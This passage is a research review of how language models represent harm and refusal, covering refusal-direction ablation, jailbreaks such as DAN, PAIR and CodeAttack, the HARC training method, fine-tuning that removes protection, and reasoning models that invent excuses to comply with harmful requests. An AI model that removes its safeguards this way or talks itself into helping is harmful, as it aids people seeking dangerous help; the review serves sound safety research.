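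Arditi and colleagues named the refusal direction for its effect on refusals and left open what it represents, suggesting harm or danger as possibilities. Harm is a natural interpretation if harmful requests of every kind activate the same direction, since what they have in common is that they would cause harm.

### What the direction is necessary and sufficient for

Arditi and colleagues call the direction necessary for refusal because the models rarely refused the harmful test requests once their activations had no component along it. They call it sufficient because adding this component made the models refuse requests they would otherwise have answered. Both claims are about how the activations affect the reply, so they do not explain what about a request produces the component.

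A model that works purely by lookup could pass both tests. Suppose its activation has four numbers. The first is 1 if the request mentions bombs, the second is 1 if it mentions poison, and the third is 1 if it mentions hacking. Otherwise they are 0. The fourth is the sum of the first three, and the model refuses if this sum is above 0.5. A researcher collects harmful requests that each mention one of the three topics, in equal numbers, and harmless requests that mention none. The average activation is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 1) for the harmful requests and (0, 0, 0, 0) for the harmless ones, so the difference is d = (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 1).

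A request about bombs has the activation h = (1, 0, 0, 1). Because d doesn't have length 1, the ablation formula needs an extra division:

h′ = h − [(h · d) / (d · d)] d = (1, 0, 0, 1) − (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 1) = (2/3, −1/3, −1/3, 0)

The fourth number is now 0, so the model explains how to build the bomb. Ablation works equally well on requests about poison and hacking. Adding d to a question about baking bread raises the fourth number to 1, and the model refuses. The direction is necessary and sufficient for refusal, yet this model refuses the worried dog owner and helps defraud the grandmother. A shared direction shows that different requests lead to the same decision, but many unrelated triggers could produce that decision.

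In a forum post, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, Arditi and colleagues describe a similar structure, in which many kinds of harmful instruction lead to one "should refuse" feature. Some later evidence supports this. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) separates features common to refusals of every tested kind of harm from those specific to some kinds. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features, chosen from thousands, which researchers hope people can interpret. In a Llama model, suppressing the common features stopped refusals, while suppressing the specific ones alone had little effect. The specific features probably represent subjects such as violence or drugs and activate the common ones.

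*Finding features causally upstream of refusal*, a write-up of a short research project, traces the refusal direction back to earlier layers. For a prompt about hugging, the most influential feature it found there was for sexual content. That feature looks more like a topic than a judgement about harm, though one prompt can't show how often this happens.

### More than one direction

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, challenged the claim that there is only one refusal direction. They started with a random direction and adjusted it step by step to meet three conditions, rather than averaging activations. Adding the direction had to make the model refuse harmless requests, and ablating it had to make the model answer harmful ones while leaving its answers to harmless requests unchanged.

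The optimised directions controlled refusal about as well as the averaged ones, or better, and had fewer side effects. Ablating the averaged direction lowered Gemma 2 9B's score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, from 61.1 to 52.8. Ablating the optimised direction lowered it only to 56.7. The averaged direction therefore seems to include something that refusal doesn't need.

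Wollschläger and colleagues then searched for sets of perpendicular directions, b₁ to bₙ, such that any mixture of them also controls refusal:

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, where no λ is negative

They call such a set of mixtures a cone. In two dimensions, with b₁ = (1, 0) and b₂ = (0, 1), the cone is the quarter of the plane between the two arrows. They found cones with up to five dimensions in the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested. The least effective directions in a cone became weaker as the number of dimensions grew, but they weakened less in larger Qwen models than in small ones.

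Perpendicular directions can still depend on each other, because a later layer can compute one from the other. When Wollschläger and colleagues ablated one of two perpendicular refusal directions, the other also became weaker in later layers. They therefore looked for directions where ablating one leaves the strength of the others unchanged at every layer. They found several, though each new one tended to be less effective. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating more of these directions together stopped more refusals, and ablating four stopped more than ablating the averaged direction. We would expect this if the directions influence refusal by at least partly separate routes.

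The model's input can also affect these routes. Wollschläger and colleagues searched for strings of text that would weaken the first independent direction when added to a harmful request. The strings they found weakened it, and the model then gave harmful answers 36 per cent of the time.

These findings don't establish how many ideas of harm a model has. Wollschläger and colleagues suggest that the independent directions correspond to distinct concepts, but they did not test what each one represents. They also optimised every direction towards the same target answers, which they had produced with the averaged direction. Five directions might represent five kinds of harm, or one might control the apology in a refusal and another the moral objection.

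*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) gives some support to the second possibility. It breaks the refusal direction in small models into features for hedging, official-sounding language, politeness and apology. The only feature it tests by intervention controls the first word of the refusal. However, it ranks features partly by comparing refusals with wrong answers, rather than harmful requests with harmless ones, so it could easily have missed a feature for harm.

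### Refusals that have nothing to do with harm

Models also decline requests that wouldn't hurt anyone, such as a request to transcribe a recording the user forgot to attach. If the refusal direction represented only harm, it shouldn't affect these refusals. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) derived 11 directions from different kinds of refusal. Six came from harmful or sensitive requests and one from requests for legal or other professional advice. The other four came from requests that were incomplete, had no definite answer, were beyond the model's abilities or treated the model as a person.

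For each kind, they averaged activations over 32 prompts that the model should decline and 32 that it should answer. They compared the resulting directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The table gives some results for Gemma 2 9B.

| | Crime | Hate speech | Professional advice | Incomplete | Beyond its abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
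| Crime | 1 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Hate speech | 0.92 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Professional advice | 0.80 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| Incomplete | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 1 | 0.63 |
| Beyond its abilities | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 1 |

Many pairs of directions had a cosine similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, or an angle of roughly 53 to 66 degrees. Chance variation in the prompts can't explain these differences, because directions that Joad and colleagues estimated from separate samples of the same kind of prompt had an average similarity above 0.95.

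Joad and colleagues then steered Gemma along each direction and tested it on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. With strong steering along any of the 11 directions, Gemma refused at least 92 per cent of the harmful prompts and at least 93 per cent of the harmless ones. Llama 3 8B and Qwen-7B behaved similarly, except that the direction for incomplete requests had a weaker effect. Joad and colleagues conclude that the directions all work as a single control, with nearly the same trade-off between refusing harmful prompts and refusing harmless ones.

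This overstates the similarity, because any direction that makes a model refuse almost everything will give almost the same results. At three-tenths of that strength, Gemma refused 91 to 99 per cent of harmful prompts and 38 to 82 per cent of harmless ones, depending on the direction. The four directions unrelated to safety or advice caused the fewest refusals of harmless prompts, at 38 to 40 per cent. Joad and colleagues acknowledge that the directions can still be told apart at moderate strengths.

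The choice of direction also changed the reasons models gave for refusing. Joad and colleagues asked how to steal money from an old lady. Steering along the direction for incomplete requests led to the reply that the question made no sense, while steering along the direction for requests beyond the model's abilities led to the reply that a text-based AI has no body. So steering can make a model refuse to help with theft without any sign that it is responding to harm.

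### A shared core, and what remains without it

To find out why such different directions have similar effects, Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders. For each kind of refusal, they ranked 16,384 features by how much more often they were active on refused prompts than on answered ones. A direction built from only the top ten features could make the models refuse, while features chosen at random had much weaker effects.

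Joad and colleagues also compared the top 1,000 features for each kind of refusal. In each of three layers of Gemma, any two lists shared at least 731 features. They report that all 11 lists shared nearly 900, but that is too high, because all the lists together can't share more features than the least similar pair does. Lists this long probably also include many features that barely distinguish refused prompts from answered ones. A common core is plausible, but its size is uncertain.

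Each kind of refusal also had its own features, such as ones for harassment, instructions for crimes or translation of audio. The meaning of the shared features is less clear. In a mixed set of prompts, one shared feature responded to requests that depended on missing or external material, while in a set about crime it responded to requests for malware or people's private details. These requests have little in common except that the model should decline them, so the feature may represent that decision rather than harm. GPT-4 wrote these descriptions from the 20 prompts that activated each feature most, so they are only a rough guide.

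Joad and colleagues next ablated a single direction derived from safety refusals. For each kind of prompt, the table shows the percentage of 47 prompts that each model still refused. Gemma had refused all of these prompts before the ablation, so it started at 100 per cent, but the other models may have started lower.

| Kind of request | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 0 | 11 | 4 |
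| Hate speech | 0 | 2 | 11 |
| Other safety concerns | 15 | 43 | 17 |
| Incomplete | 34 | 11 | 15 |
| No definite answer | 45 | 49 | 28 |
| Beyond the model's abilities | 45 | 38 | 28 |
| Treats the model as a person | 45 | 40 | 47 |

Ablating the direction in Gemma eliminated refusals of requests involving crime and hate speech. It also stopped most refusals unrelated to safety, though between a third and a half of those remained. The direction therefore isn't specific to harm, but it doesn't control every kind of refusal either.

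Whether ablation works also depends heavily on how researchers choose the direction. Adding any of the 11 directions was enough to make Gemma refuse, but ablating any one of them stopped at most 14 per cent of its refusals on a mixed set of prompts. Ablating directions built from short questions of several kinds stopped 79 per cent on average. Arditi and colleagues may have had more success with ablation partly because they searched many layers and token positions for the direction that worked best.

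### The case for a harm concept

The best evidence for a harm concept in these results is that directions from different kinds of harmful request are so similar. The directions for crime and hate speech have a similarity of 0.92, and subject matter is unlikely to explain this, because each kind of refusal covered many subjects. The source of the prompts doesn't fully explain it either. Joad and colleagues took the incomplete requests and one set of harmful requests from CoCoNot, and the crime requests from SORRY-Bench. The direction for the harmful CoCoNot requests was closer to the direction for crime (0.89) than to the direction for incomplete requests (0.55).

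Still, the choice of harmless prompts could have inflated many of the similarities. SORRY-Bench and CoCoNot don't supply harmless prompts, so Joad and colleagues took them from WildGuardMix. Suppose we describe each prompt with three numbers, for harm, missing information and the style of WildGuardMix. A crime request is (1, 0, 0), an incomplete request is (0, 1, 0) and a harmless prompt is (0, 0, 1). Subtracting the harmless prompt from each request gives (1, 0, −1) and (0, 1, −1), which have a cosine similarity of 0.5, although the original requests have a similarity of 0.

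Two of the 11 directions avoid this problem because each used harmful and harmless prompts from the same collection, WildGuardMix for one and XSTest for the other. Their similarity to each other is 0.63, while their similarities to the four directions unrelated to safety or advice range from −0.06 to 0.31. The XSTest direction is especially informative because XSTest's harmless prompts also contain alarming words. Refusals of harmful requests therefore seem to share something that vocabulary doesn't explain and that most other refusals largely lack.

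That shared component could be harm, or it could be a decision to refuse on safety grounds. Joad and colleagues built the directions from harmful prompts that the model refused and harmless ones that it answered, so both explanations predict the same result. The high similarity between the directions for crime and professional advice suggests a decision to refuse, because giving legal advice without a licence is usually a matter of policy, though bad advice can also hurt people.

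Arditi and colleagues found that the refusal direction was already present in base models, which have had no safety training, and that it distinguished harmful instructions from harmless ones there too. Safety training may therefore have attached refusal to an existing representation of harm instead of building a list of forbidden requests.

But base models already refuse some requests, so the direction could have represented refusal before safety training. *Base LLMs refuse too* reports that Pythia 12B, a base model trained on text from before ChatGPT existed, refused 13 per cent of harmful requests. It refused all of them when the prompt first described a chat with a polite and helpful assistant, though many of its refusals were incompetent.

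Similar representations also appear in models with very different designs. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) compares a transformer with Falcon-Mamba-7B, which doesn't use the transformer's attention mechanism. A single rotation, which preserves all lengths and angles, carried the refusal direction from the transformer to Falcon-Mamba, where it still controlled refusals. A probe could also distinguish harmful prompts in Falcon-Mamba from harmless ones with matching wording. This makes it unlikely that the direction is an accident of one design, but it doesn't rule out lookup, since two models could learn the same list of topics from similar training data.

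### What would settle it

Most of these experiments change a direction and observe whether the model refuses. To show that a harm concept drives refusal, researchers would need to find out what activates that direction. If the model has a separate harmfulness direction, they could strengthen only that one on harmful requests the model normally answers, and see whether it starts to refuse. The result would be most convincing for a kind of harm not used to find the harmfulness direction, because a feature tied to particular topics should fail there.

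The answer may also differ between models. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) examines what refusal depends on in four models. In OLMo, it depended on harm, which an intervention confirmed. The same appeared true of GPT-OSS, but the evidence was only correlational. In a third model, refusal depended on moral content more broadly, and in the fourth, the results couldn't distinguish between harm and broader moral content. Even if a single direction controls refusal in both kinds of model, one that responds to broader moral content might refuse to help someone write a cruel but harmless joke.

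## Do models recognise harm separately from deciding to refuse?

A model could have a harmfulness direction, separate from its refusal direction, that stays active even when the model complies with a harmful request. Zhao and colleagues looked for such a direction by reading activations at two places in the prompt.

### The end of the request and the end of the prompt

The software around a chat model adds the same few tokens after every user request, including a marker that closes the user's turn. When Zhao and colleagues removed these tokens, the models refused far fewer harmful requests. The requests were as harmful as before, so something other than harm was helping to trigger the refusals.

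Zhao and colleagues therefore compared the last token of the user's request with the last token of the whole prompt, which comes immediately before the answer. At the last token of the request, the model has processed the entire request but none of the fixed tokens that follow it.

They sorted requests into four groups, according to whether each request was harmful and whether the model refused it. All were plain requests with no attempt to trick the model. They averaged the activations for the two groups that the model had handled correctly, which gave one centre for refused harmful requests (c₁) and another for accepted harmless requests (c₂). They could then score any other activation h by which centre it was closer to:

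S(h) = cos(h, c₁) − cos(h, c₂)

A positive score means that the activation is closer to the refused harmful requests. The table shows where the two mishandled groups fell.

| Group | At the end of the request, closer to | At the end of the prompt, closer to |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests that the model accepted | Refused harmful requests | Accepted harmless requests |
| Harmless requests that the model refused | Accepted harmless requests | Refused harmful requests |

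The model's activations clustered by whether the request was harmful at the last token of the request, and by whether the model went on to refuse at the last token of the prompt, a few tokens later. When the model was about to answer a harmful request, its activations were similar to those for other harmful requests at the first position and to those for harmless requests at the second.

Zhao and colleagues also checked the other fixed tokens and a few tokens before the end of the request. The request's last token was the only position where both mishandled groups fell on the correct side in every model.

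Zhao and colleagues raise an objection to their own reading of the second column. The activations at the end of the prompt may also represent harm, and the model may have misjudged these requests. It would then accept a harmful request because it mistook the request for a harmless one, and grouping the requests by response would be the same as grouping them by that mistaken judgement. Comparing positions can't rule this out, so they intervened on the activations.

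### The reply inversion test

The harmfulness direction is the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless requests at the last token of the request. In Llama 2, its cosine similarity to the refusal direction is only about 0.1. But steering along either direction makes the models refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone can't show that the two do different things.

Zhao and colleagues designed a reply inversion test in which recognising harm and refusing lead to opposite replies. The prompt states what a user wants to do, asks whether this could cause harm, and tells the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. "Certainly" usually begins a helpful answer, and "No" is a natural word for refusing. Adding a direction that represents harm should therefore produce "Certainly", while adding one that only pushes the model towards words of refusal should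 produce "No".

| What the user wants to make | Answer without steering | After changing the harmfulness direction | After adding the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| A bomb | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

The bomb example is more revealing because adding the refusal direction made the model answer that building a bomb could not cause harm. If that direction represented harm, adding it should have made the model more likely to answer "Certainly".

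The test depends on the two prescribed answers. A reader of the authors' forum post objected that answering "No" to a question isn't refusing to answer it. One of the authors replied that the direction seems to bring out words of refusal, whose meaning depends on the context. The author added that without the prescribed answers, steering along the refusal direction sometimes makes the model ignore the question and decline, and sometimes the model still says something like "No". The experiment is therefore good evidence that the refusal direction doesn't represent a judgement about harm, but it doesn't show whether the direction represents a decision to decline or only the words used to decline.

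The evidence about the harmfulness direction is stronger in one respect. Adding the direction makes the model refuse when asked for a cake recipe and say "Certainly" when asked whether baking a cake could cause harm. A preference for particular words can't explain both replies, but reading the request as harmful can. The test is less able to separate harm from dangerous subject matter than from refusal, because a model that confused cakes with explosives would give the same two replies.

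### Models that have lost their refusals

If models represent harm and refusal separately, we should be able to damage one without damaging the other. Zhao and colleagues trained models to accept harmful requests and found that this barely changed their internal representations of harm. This fits the earlier result for code-writing models, in which probes could still detect harmful requests after most refusals had disappeared.

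Jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's refusals, can have a similar effect. They generally lowered the refusal reading at the end of the prompt, but the harm reading at the end of the request stayed high for some of them.

Zhao and colleagues turned this into a detector called Latent Guard, which flags a request if its activation is closer to the harmful centre than to the harmless one. On harmful requests reworded with persuasive arguments, Latent Guard was right 75 per cent of the time using Qwen2's activations, compared with 17.8 per cent for Llama Guard 3 8B, a guard model from Meta.

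The test used prompts that had already got the model to comply, so the 75 per cent also estimates how often Qwen2 recognised the harm in a persuasive request and helped anyway. In the other quarter of cases, the attack seems to have hidden the harm as well. All these prompts were harmful, but Latent Guard wasn't simply flagging everything, because it also did well on harmless requests that the models had wrongly refused. The 57-point gap isn't typical. Across all the attacks, Zhao and colleagues describe Latent Guard as comparable to Llama Guard 3 or better, and softened wording remains a weakness.

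### Attacks that hide the harm

In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined how different jailbreaks affect the two readings. The table shows their results for successful jailbreak prompts at a late layer of Llama-3.1-8B.

| Attack | How it works | Harm reading | Refusal reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAN | Tells the model to play a character without rules | High | Suppressed |
| PAIR | Has another model reword the request | Lower than for harmless requests | Active |
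| CodeAttack | Hides the request in a programming task | Close to that of harmless requests | Close to that of harmless requests |

Only the DAN result fits a model that recognises harm and complies anyway. The PAIR result is puzzling because the refusal reading was active and the model still helped. In Qwen2.5-7B, the harm and refusal readings were both moderate to high for DAN and PAIR, yet both attacks worked. The refusal reading at the end of the prompt evidently doesn't determine what the model will do.

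Chua and colleagues then measured both readings while the models wrote their answers, using new directions taken from the first 32 tokens of harmful, harmless and refusing answers. The harm reading rose to about the level of other harmful answers with DAN and PAIR, but only moderately with CodeAttack. They conclude that a model can recognise harmful content while writing it, even if it missed the harm in the request.

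This claim goes a little beyond the evidence. They plotted each attack at the token where its reading was highest, which makes recognition look stronger than it would at an average token. The harmful and harmless answers were also on different subjects, so the reading may partly reflect subject rather than harm.

### Training the two directions to act together

If some attacks succeed because harm and refusal come apart, joining them should help. Chua and colleagues' method, HARC, trains a small set of added weights, equal to about 1 per cent of the model's own. Let p_harm be the cosine similarity between the activation at the end of the request and the harmfulness direction, and let p_ref be the corresponding figure for refusal at the end of the prompt. For a harmful request, the training penalty is

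L = max(0, 0.5 − p_harm) + max(0, 0.5 − p_ref)

Suppose a model represents a request as harmful (p_harm = 0.6) but is not about to refuse it (p_ref = 0.1). The first term is zero and the second is 0.4, so training raises the refusal reading. For a harmless request, training penalises any positive reading of harm or refusal. HARC applies the same rule to the first 32 tokens of the answer. It also trains the model to imitate refusals of harmful requests and penalises changes to its answers to harmless ones.

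Chua and colleagues removed parts of the method to find out what each contributed. In the table, the attack score averages a judge's ratings over PAIR, CodeAttack and a persuasion attack. A score of 0 means the model always declined or redirected the user, and 100 means it always gave the full harmful answer. The refusal columns show the percentage of harmless XSTest prompts that the model refused.

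| Training | Llama 8B attack score | Llama 8B harmless refused | Qwen 7B attack score | Qwen 7B harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2 | 10.9 | 63.1 | 9.1 |
| Imitating sample answers only | 18.0 | 23.9 | 31.2 | 33.9 |
| Imitating refusals, with the penalty for changing harmless answers | 23.3 | 6.5 | 40.0 | 9.6 |
| Full HARC | 12.0 | 3.5 | 17.3 | 2.6 |

The methods in the last two rows differ only in whether they include training on the directions. Adding it roughly halved attack scores and also reduced over-refusal, whereas most of the corrections described earlier improved one at the expense of the other. We would expect both to improve if refusals had come to depend more on harm and less on what requests look like. The models' average scores on tests of general ability barely changed.

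However, the results don't prove that refusal now depends on the harm reading, because the formula adds two separate penalties and a model can satisfy it by raising each reading independently. After training, the two directions were more similar in the layers that HARC targeted. That is consistent with a link between them, but it could also happen if both followed the same harmful training prompts.

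Linking harm recognition to refusal does not easily explain the PAIR results on its own. In the original Llama model, PAIR prompts had a lower harm reading than harmless requests, so tying refusal to that reading should not have made the model refuse them. But HARC reduced the PAIR score from 47 to 6, and a version trained only on the prompt readings reduced it to 8. Training must have changed how the model represented these requests or made it refuse them for some other reason. Training the model only to imitate sample answers reduced the score to 4.7, though with far more over-refusal.

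CodeAttack fits the explanation better. Its prompts barely registered as harmful before or after training, and its score fell only from 35 to 29 in Llama and from 41.7 to 34 in Qwen. Chua and colleagues acknowledge that their method can strengthen a model's existing recognition of harm but can't create it.

HARC has other drawbacks. In the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, it reduced the average score over four attacks from 52.3 to 14.8, but refusals of harmless prompts rose from 0.4 to 3.5 per cent on XSTest and from 2.7 to 14.8 per cent on CoCoNot. The 70-billion-parameter Llama also refused more harmless prompts on both tests. Anyone with access to the weights of the 8-billion-parameter Llama could undo the protection with about 160 harmful training examples, roughly as many as ordinary refusal training withstood. Chua and colleagues did not test attackers who know how HARC works.

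### Models that talk themselves out of refusing

Reasoning models write a chain of thought before answering, so their interpretation of a request can change after the prompt has ended. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) studied open models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters that developers had trained further on harmless maths, science or programming problems. The original chat models gave harmful answers to less than 5 per cent of StrongREJECT prompts, but after reasoning training the figure rose to between 60 and 95 per cent. Both figures count an answer as harmful if it contains at least one useful detail.

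In 20 to 60 per cent of the harmful responses, the model had reasoned its way into helping. When asked for a strategy to steal customers' credit card details from a shop, one model reasoned that the user might be a security professional testing the shop's defences, although nothing in the request suggested this. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking. They found none of the phrases common in self-jailbreaking, such as "maybe the user", in the published training data of s1.1, one of the model families they tested.

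The models usually recognised that the requests were harmful. In more than 85 per cent of these cases, they wrote in their chain of thought that the request was harmful or illegal. When Yong and Bach asked the models directly whether each request was safe, they labelled 95 to 99 per cent of the requests unsafe. The second result is weak evidence by itself because every request was harmful.

Yong and Bach studied the internal workings of the 7-billion-parameter s1.1. They found a direction for perceived harm by telling its parent model to label requests as unsafe in one condition and safe in another, then comparing the activations. They found a compliance direction by telling it to help or to decline. As in the experiments by Zhao and colleagues, the two directions were only weakly aligned, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1.

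They then measured how single sentences in the chain of thought changed each reading, using 102 hand-checked cases. For comparison, they kept the reasoning before each sentence and had the model rewrite that sentence until it no longer contained an excuse for helping.

| Sentence in the chain of thought | Change in compliance reading | Change in harm reading |
|---|---|---|
| Excuse for helping | +3.1 | −2.9 |
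| Rewritten without an excuse | −0.2 | +0.1 |

The model's own excuses therefore lowered its harm reading. When Yong and Bach steered the model back along the perceived harm direction just after an excuse, it refused more often, and stronger steering produced more refusals. This comes close to the decisive experiment described at the end of the previous section, strengthening only the harm reading on requests that a model normally answers. The result supports the idea that harm readings influence refusals, but it is not conclusive, because the direction came from instructions to label requests as unsafe and could partly represent giving that label.

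A self-jailbreaking model therefore does more than ignore a harm it has recognised. Reasoning training had already made s1.1 much more compliant before it began to reason about a request, and its excuses then also lowered the harm reading. In a sense, the excuses are sound reasoning from invented facts, since a request to test a shop's security would be less harmful than a request to rob its customers.

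Adding 50 examples of reasoning about safety to the training data reduced harmful answers from 80.2 to 4.9 per cent. The model's compliance reading also fell, but about 37 per cent of its safe responses still contained excuses in the chain of thought. The added examples therefore seem to have worked mainly by reducing the model's tendency to comply.

Other research also finds that reasoning models can settle on a refusal, or abandon one, after the prompt ends. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) found that holding the chain of thought fixed made it much easier to predict whether a model would refuse. In models trained to imitate another model's reasoning, small differences in the opening sentence could decide the outcome. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) reports that in some reasoning models, scores from a probe trained to detect refusal stay high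 throughout the chain of thought, then drop sharply at the fixed tokens just before the answer. The paper takes the high scores as a sign that the model has recognised harm. But because the probe was trained on refusal, the drop shows the model abandoning a refusal, not necessarily ignoring harm it had recognised.

### Which outcome the evidence supports

Several of these failures match the third outcome, in which a model has a harm concept but narrower cues drive its refusals. The harm reading was high but the answer was still harmful for the plain harmful requests that models accepted, the DAN prompts in Llama and the models trained to comply. When models refused harmless requests, the harm reading was low. Steering along the harm reading does change whether models refuse, but other influences can outweigh it, and some, such as the fixed tokens after the request, have nothing to do with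 harm.

In other failures, the model showed little or no sign of recognising harm when it read the request. This happened with CodeAttack, with PAIR in Llama, and with about a quarter of the successful persuasion prompts in Qwen2. A stronger link between recognising harm and refusing wouldn't help with these requests unless the model recognised the harm later, while writing its answer.

Zhao and colleagues claim too much when they describe a model's position between the two centres as its belief about whether a request is harmful. Every activation is closer to one centre or the other, so by this measure a model would have a belief even about a request unlike anything in either group. We would also expect a belief to show up consistently however it is measured, but Yong and Bach's results depended on which tokens they used to calculate the perceived harm direction. Before s1.1 began to reason,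 StrongREJECT prompts read as safe when the direction came from answer tokens and as clearly unsafe when it came from prompt tokens. In the example they traced, the harm reading fell during self-jailbreaking with both methods, so changes in a reading may be more reliable than its absolute level.

It is also uncertain how far the separation extends to other models. Zhao and colleagues studied Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2, while Yong and Bach made their internal measurements on a single 7-billion-parameter model. Chua and colleagues compared five model families with 7 to 14 billion parameters and found that harm and refusal were clearly separate at the prompt in Llama and Gemma but more entangled in Mistral. HARC's results at 70 and 72 billion parameters suggest something similar holds in larger models. Outsiders can't read the activations of the leading commercial assistants. Many of these assistants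 also reason before they answer, so even an accurate internal signal of harm at the end of the request might not last until the model replies.

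## Do internal harm readings follow meaning or wording?

Whether a harm reading follows meaning or wording depends on the requests researchers used to find it. In public collections, harmful requests are often blunt instructions with alarming words, while most harmless requests are not. A direction or probe built from these collections could follow the wording instead of the harm and still give the right reading on bluntly worded harmful requests.

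### Probes that fail on unfamiliar data

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the activations of three chat models to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. The probes were more than 98 per cent accurate on new prompts from the collections used in training, but much less accurate on other collections. Probes trained on harmful requests from BeaverTailsEval and everyday requests from Alpaca recognised only 34 to 43 per cent of AdvBench's harmful requests.

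Classifying the familiar collections evidently didn't require a concept of harm. A classifier that counted words and short phrases, without access to the model, did nearly as well as the probes. Probes on the first layer, where a model has barely begun to combine words, were also right 94 to 98 per cent of the time.

Wang and colleagues then had a language model replace the dangerous words in harmful requests with harmless ones while keeping the sentence pattern, producing requests such as "how to make a bread". The probes still flagged most of these as harmful. With Gemma 3 4B, several types of probe correctly classified only about 23 to 30 per cent of the rewritten requests as harmless. When the researchers changed the sentence patterns too, accuracy rose to 83 per cent for one type and 90 per cent for another. The requests were harmless both times, so the probes must have been responding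 to the pattern.

Wang withdrew an earlier version of the paper in November 2025 because of errors in the experimental procedure. These figures come from the revised version posted that December. Wang and colleagues published the study in conference proceedings in July 2026.

The study shows that these probes learned surface patterns, but it is weaker evidence about what the models encode. Wang and colleagues also asked the models whether prompts were harmful, and the models answered correctly at least 96.5 per cent of the time on every collection. They conclude that the models understand harm and the probes fail to use that understanding. But they asked only about the original prompts, on which counting words also works well, so asking about the bread would have been a better test.

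### Why a probe can miss harm that a model encodes

A probe can fail in this way even if the activations encode harm perfectly. For example, suppose an activation consists of two numbers. The first is 1 if the request is harmful and 0 otherwise. The second is 2 if the request has the blunt phrasing typical of datasets of harmful requests and 0 otherwise.

A researcher builds a probe from blunt harmful requests, whose mean activation is (1, 2), and ordinary harmless ones, whose mean activation is (0, 0). The probe scores a request by taking the dot product of its activation with the difference in means, (1, 2). The blunt harmful requests score 1 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 5 and the ordinary ones score 0. The probe flags any request that scores above the midpoint, 2.5.

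| Request | Activation | Score | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful and blunt | (1, 2) | 5 | Yes |
| Harmless but blunt | (0, 2) | 4 | Yes |
| Harmful but mildly worded | (1, 0) | 1 | No |
| Ordinary | (0, 0) | 0 | No |

The probe flags the bread request and misses the mildly worded harmful one, although the first number correctly indicated harm every time. If the researcher had compared blunt harmful requests with blunt harmless ones, the difference would have been (1, 0), and the probe would have tracked only harm. So we need to know whether better-matched training data produce better probes.

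*The Illusion of Intent* (2026) reports some early evidence that harm probes can depend on wording. Removing the most predictive words from prompts lowered its probes' AUC from 1.0 to below 0.10. Guessing gives 0.5, so the probes were ranking the prompts mostly backwards, perhaps because the remaining cues were misleading. In a pilot study, training on pairs of prompts with the same vocabulary but different intent made the probes more reliable.

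In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on XSTest, whose harmless prompts contain the same alarming words as its harmful ones. Probes on four base models had an AUC of 0.88 to 0.93 on types of prompt left out of training, compared with 0.73 for the best classifier that saw only the text. The activations therefore held information about harm that the text classifier couldn't extract.

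On OR-Bench, however, much of this advantage disappeared. The probes' AUC was 0.67 to 0.84, and the text classifier's was 0.64. At their default cut-off, the probes flagged 29 to 42 per cent of OR-Bench's harmless prompts that sound harmful, but at most 3 per cent of ordinary instructions. Tsatsos concludes that the probes respond partly to how harmful a prompt sounds.

### Probes on matched pairs

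Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, tested probes on 450 pairs of requests. The two requests in each pair share a topic and have a similar form, but only one asks for something harmful. Language models wrote the pairs, and Schwarz checked each by hand.

Schwarz first trained probes for five models in the usual way, on harmful requests from AdvBench and ordinary ones from Alpaca. The probes had an AUC of at least 0.996 on a broad test, but only 0.70 to 0.86 on the main set of 70 pairs, each made up of a harmful request and a harmless partner. They still gave the harmful request the higher score in 83 to 93 per cent of pairs, but no single cut-off separated harmful from harmless requests well across the whole set. The original cut-offs caught at least 94 per cent of the harmful requests but also flagged 69 to 99 per cent of the harmless ones. A dangerous topic seems to have raised both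 scores in a pair, with harm raising the harmful request's score a little more.

Text classifiers with the same training did worse on the pairs, with an AUC of 0.54 to 0.57, barely better than guessing. So even with this poorly matched training, the activation probes captured some information about harm beyond vocabulary.

When Schwarz trained probes for three of the models on some of the pairs and tested them on the rest, their AUC rose to between 0.98 and 0.995. The usual training had evidently missed a distinction present in the activations. But text-only classifiers trained on the pairs also reached 0.91 to 0.96, so the harmful and harmless requests still differed in vocabulary. A judge model rated the form as similar in only 72 per cent of pairs. These pairs are better matched than most, but a probe could still do well on them without detecting harm.

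Research on prompt injections shows how much the choice of harmless training examples matters. In these attacks, someone hides instructions in something an AI agent reads, such as an email. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) found that ordinary probes for such attacks flagged 92 to 98 per cent of harmless texts formatted like the attacks, in applications the probes had trained on. Probes flagged only 3 to 16 per cent when their training data also included similar harmless texts and versions of the attack conversations without the attack.

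The task a model is performing when a researcher reads its activations can also affect the results. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, added a short instruction to classify the prompt and read the activations at the end of that instruction. This raised AUC on unfamiliar collections by up to about 4 points, mainly in Llama and Gemma. The method ranked prompts about as well with the meaningless labels A and B as with "malicious" and "benign". David and Fomin don't claim that their probe reads harm itself.

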